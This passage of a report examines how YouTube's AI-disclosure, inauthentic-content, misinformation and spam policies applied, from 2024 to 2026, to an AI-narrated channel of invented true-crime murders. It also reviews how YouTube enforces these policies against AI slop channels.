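YouTube introduced its disclosure rule in March 2024, a few months after Paul started the channel. The rule, announced in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, required creators to disclose realistic content made with generative AI, meaning anything a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. They did not have to disclose obvious fantasy, small edits, or AI help with scripts, ideas and captions.

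By May 2024, a YouTube help page listed three kinds of content to disclose. One concerned real people, another concerned footage of real places or events, and the third was "a realistic-looking scene that didn't actually occur".

Larson told Kaleidoscope that Paul "wasn't violating any of YouTube's policies around AI". He was right about parts of the videos. The rule exempted the half of the script that ChatGPT wrote. It covered copies of another person's voice, but nobody has suggested that the narrator's voice was a copy. Most of the examples on the help page involved real people, and Paul's characters were fictional.

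On the wording of the rule, Paul should have disclosed the pictures. The rule covered images as well as video, and one of its examples was a realistic tornado heading for a real city that no tornado had threatened. A picture of police cars outside a murder house in Littleton, where no such murder took place, is much the same, and some viewers mistook it for a real event. YouTube has never ruled publicly on the point. Larson may have based his remark on the company's email to him, which gave only child safety as the reason.

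Breaking the rule carried little immediate risk. In March 2024 YouTube said it would give creators time to adjust before looking at enforcement. By May it was warning that creators who "consistently" failed to disclose could have content removed or lose their place in the YouTube Partner Program. Paul's channel had more than 150 unlabelled videos, which would seem to meet that standard. YouTube could also have added a label itself, which would not have affected Paul's right to earn money.

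In 2024, most labels appeared in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. YouTube put a more prominent label on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health, elections and news. It did not list crime as an example, although a supposed murder case might have counted as news.

A label would not have told viewers that the murder was invented, either. The rule dealt with how creators made their pictures and sound, while Paul's critics mainly objected that the story was false. A documentary about a real killing would need the same label if it used realistic AI reconstructions, but someone who made up a murder and read it aloud over stock photographs would not need one.

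YouTube had no obvious rule against that. In its policy log, the misinformation entries from 2020 to 2025 concern elections and medicine. The closest rule on murder dates from January 2024, when YouTube began penalizing realistic simulations of dead children, or of victims of well-known violent events, describing their own deaths. In February 2025 it extended the rule to dead people in general. Paul's narrator told stories about invented people, which Paul said spared real victims. Both versions of the rule protect real victims, so neither would have applied to his videos.

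In January 2025, the month the channel disappeared, YouTube also announced stricter enforcement against titles and thumbnails that promise something a video doesn't deliver. Paul's "(True Crime Documentary)" label arguably made such a promise. But YouTube began the enforcement in India and focused mainly on news and politics, so it probably wouldn't have affected him for some time.

### "Inauthentic" content

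On 15 July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content", meaning videos that are mass-produced or repetitive. YouTube called this a minor update and said that such videos had never been eligible to earn money. It told NPR (2025) the same. Some creators were unsure whether the company was turning against AI, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that YouTube had assured them they could still use AI tools and get paid.

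One example YouTube gave at the time was a channel that uploads many narrated stories with only superficial differences between them. True Crime Case Files comes close to that, since its videos had similar synthetic narration and still pictures, and all moved from an affair to a murder to a trial. The policy also lists image slideshows, templated storylines, and AI content made from generic templates without the creator's own perspective.

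Paul could reasonably have argued that his channel complied with the policy, and a reviewer could have decided either way. The policy allows channels to follow a pattern if the substance of each video differs, and his videos had new characters, towns and plots. It doesn't allow slideshows with little or no narrative, but his had 25 minutes of it. He also wrote half of each script.

If YouTube had decided against Paul, he would have lost the advertising income from the whole channel, because the policy applies to channels rather than single videos. Viewers could still have watched the Littleton video and believed it. But Paul lived off the channel, so he might have stopped making new videos or moved to podcasts sooner.

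YouTube says it already banned earning money from such content before it renamed the rule in 2025, but the channel was earning money in 2024. One reason may be how YouTube checks channels. Its reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, its titles and its description. On Paul's channel they would have found a series of similar murder stories and a promise of real investigations. The procedure doesn't require reviewers to check whether a murder happened.

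### Labels that YouTube applies itself

YouTube's 2026 version of the disclosure rule relies less on creators' honesty. Creators must still disclose realistic scenes that did not occur, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*. In 2024, YouTube could already add labels itself in some cases. It now automatically labels videos made with its own AI tools, videos its systems identify as AI-made, and files with C2PA metadata, an embedded record of how a file was made.

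The label is also easier to see. According to YouTube's *AI* page, it may appear directly below the player on long videos that contain photorealistic AI material, so somebody watching a 25-minute murder story would no longer have to open the description to find it.

This system might well have caught True Crime Case Files. The faces were glossy but meant to pass for photographs, and the voice was synthetic. Paul could still have contested the label, because creators who think YouTube has made a mistake can usually change the disclosure by answering "No" to the question about AI. They can't do this if the file has C2PA metadata, if YouTube's own tools made the video or if somebody at YouTube has reviewed it. According to the *AI* page, creators also can't remove a label when there is high confidence that the video is AI-made.

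Paul never named his image generator, so nobody knows whether its pictures carried the metadata. He had left the label out on purpose and might have been willing to click "No", but that would have meant giving YouTube a false answer, which is harder to explain away than an omission. If the label had stayed, he would have kept the video and its income.

Indicator identified 24 similar courtroom and bodycam channels. Some displayed a visible label, but several others used no labels, used them inconsistently or wrongly marked AI videos as "auto-dubbed". Indicator's total of 1.7 billion views excludes more than 800 million for Courtroom Consequences, because that channel had only recently started posting such material.

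### The July 2026 categories

In July 2026 YouTube divided the content that cannot earn money under this policy into three categories: generic or repetitive content, "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, and AI personas on sensitive topics (Tubefilter, *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"*, 2026).

The wording on repetitive content is close to that of the 2025 policy and leaves Paul's case about as uncertain as before. The rule on personas would not have applied, because it is aimed at AI "doctors", "lawyers" and other false experts who advise viewers, and Paul's narrator only told stories.

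The off-putting category fits Paul's videos much better. It includes videos that rely on emotionally manipulative formulas, copy existing formats until they feel interchangeable, or seek to shock people purely for views. YouTube's examples include deceptive imagery or narratives, such as realistic pictures that trick viewers into believing in a fake celebrity death or natural disaster. A fake murder in Littleton is similar. Another example, the repeated use of violence without a cohesive narrative, fits less well because Paul's lurid stories had complete plots.

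According to The Desk (2026), YouTube's head of trust and safety said that channels built around off-putting material can lose monetization however they make their videos, with or without AI, so hiring actors and a narrator would not have exempted Paul's channel from the rule.

Southern (2026) reported in *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* that YouTube was clarifying its existing rules, and a company spokesperson told Tubefilter that the monetization rules "have not changed". However, the published text did change. In June 2026, its examples of inauthentic content did not yet include tricking viewers into believing in a false event. Creators reading the examples in 2025 would have learned that they could lose income for repetitive content, but not for inventing a death.

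The penalty is still only financial. Under the July 2026 guidance, YouTube would have good grounds to stop paying Paul, but not to remove any of his videos.

YouTube may soon change its rules on AI music as well. On 5 December 2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) cited a Variety report that the company would exclude AI-made music from Premium subscription royalties, though the uploads could still earn ordinary advertising revenue. YouTube had not announced the change by then, and it would not affect crime stories.

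### How often does YouTube act?

In December 2025 YouTube terminated Screen Culture and KH Studio, two AI channels that made fake film trailers and had more than a billion views between them (Landymore, *YouTube Now Shutting Down Channels Posting AI Slop*). In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content.

The most widely quoted figure for YouTube's removal of AI slop is 16 channels, with 4.7 billion views and 35 million subscribers. It comes from Kapwing, a video-editing company that had listed the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, wrote in June that YouTube had terminated all 16 in January. But Net Influencer reported that 11 had disappeared, while the other five still existed without any videos. A YouTube spokesperson confirmed 11 removals,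 for breaking policies on spam, scams and deceptive practices, according to ARY News' *YouTube deletes viral 'AI slop' channels with millions of subscribers*. The owners of the other five may have emptied them. Tubefilter, in *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026), put the total at 18 or more and noted that AI slop was still common among YouTube's most popular channels.

If a channel like Paul's had no child-safety problem, YouTube may be most likely to remove it today under the spam policy. Spam falls under the Community Guidelines, so YouTube can remove a channel for it, not just cut off its income. But YouTube hasn't explained what made those 11 channels spam, and two or three long videos a week is not an extraordinary rate.

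*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a paper by Google researchers Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system for removing this kind of spam in bulk. The researchers tested it on several types of content, including racy stories read by synthetic voices, which fairly describes Paul's work. For that type, 95% of the channels the system marked as violations were violations, and it found 83% of the violating channels in the test. However, it mainly looks for groups of coordinated accounts, partly to protect individuals experimenting with AI. Paul ran four or five channels by himself, and it isn't clear that they would have counted as a group.

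The system terminated 130,000 channels in six months, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*. The researchers said only that it ran on a major video platform, and Google has not confirmed which one, as Outlook Respawn pointed out. If it was YouTube, the 16 channels on Kapwing's list were a tiny part of the total.

Stricter enforcement also affects people who do their own work. Constantin reported complaints from "faceless" creators, who make their own videos but never appear in them, that YouTube's recommendations now favour presenters on camera. YouTube has also been testing a survey that asks viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale, which raised doubts about accuracy. Kotzer points to a mistake in which YouTube demonetized a patient who talks with an AI voice and has ALS, a disease that can destroy speech. The company later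 apologized and restored monetization.

A human presenter is weak evidence that a channel is authentic. In September 2026 Semafor exposed a network of "ghost creators", people who posed as independent commentators on camera while reading AI-generated scripts about American politics. YouTube then terminated all 13 channels named in the report, and seven related ones, for spam, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026). The disclosure rule would have been little use against these channels, because it exempts AI-generated scripts and the presenters were real.

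### Removals after press enquiries

Several of these removals followed journalists' reporting or enquiries. True Crime Case Files disappeared within days of Larson's request for comment. YouTube also removed Woman Shot A.I, a channel of graphic AI-generated shootings, after an enquiry reported in 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*. The channel started in June 2025 and posted 27 videos, which drew more than 175,000 views. A watermark showed that its owner made them with Veo, Google's video generator. In 2026 The New York Times reported on 15 channels, and YouTube told Fortune (2026) that it had removed videos that violated its child-safety policies.

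These cases can't show whether YouTube acts only when a reporter calls, because reporters write about channels that are still online when they find them. If YouTube removes a channel in its first week, there is usually nothing left to investigate and no article. Reporters also normally ask a company for comment before they publish, so a removal during their reporting will nearly always follow an enquiry. And a handful of cases is weak evidence about a site that receives more than 20 million videos a day.

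The cases show that YouTube can act quickly once somebody asks, and that its own checks had missed these channels or left them up. To learn how often it acts unprompted, researchers would have to choose channels at random, keep the list private and see which ones disappeared. Kapwing came closer to this than the reporters did because it drew up its list of 100 before the removals. But it had published its findings, so YouTube may have been responding to them.
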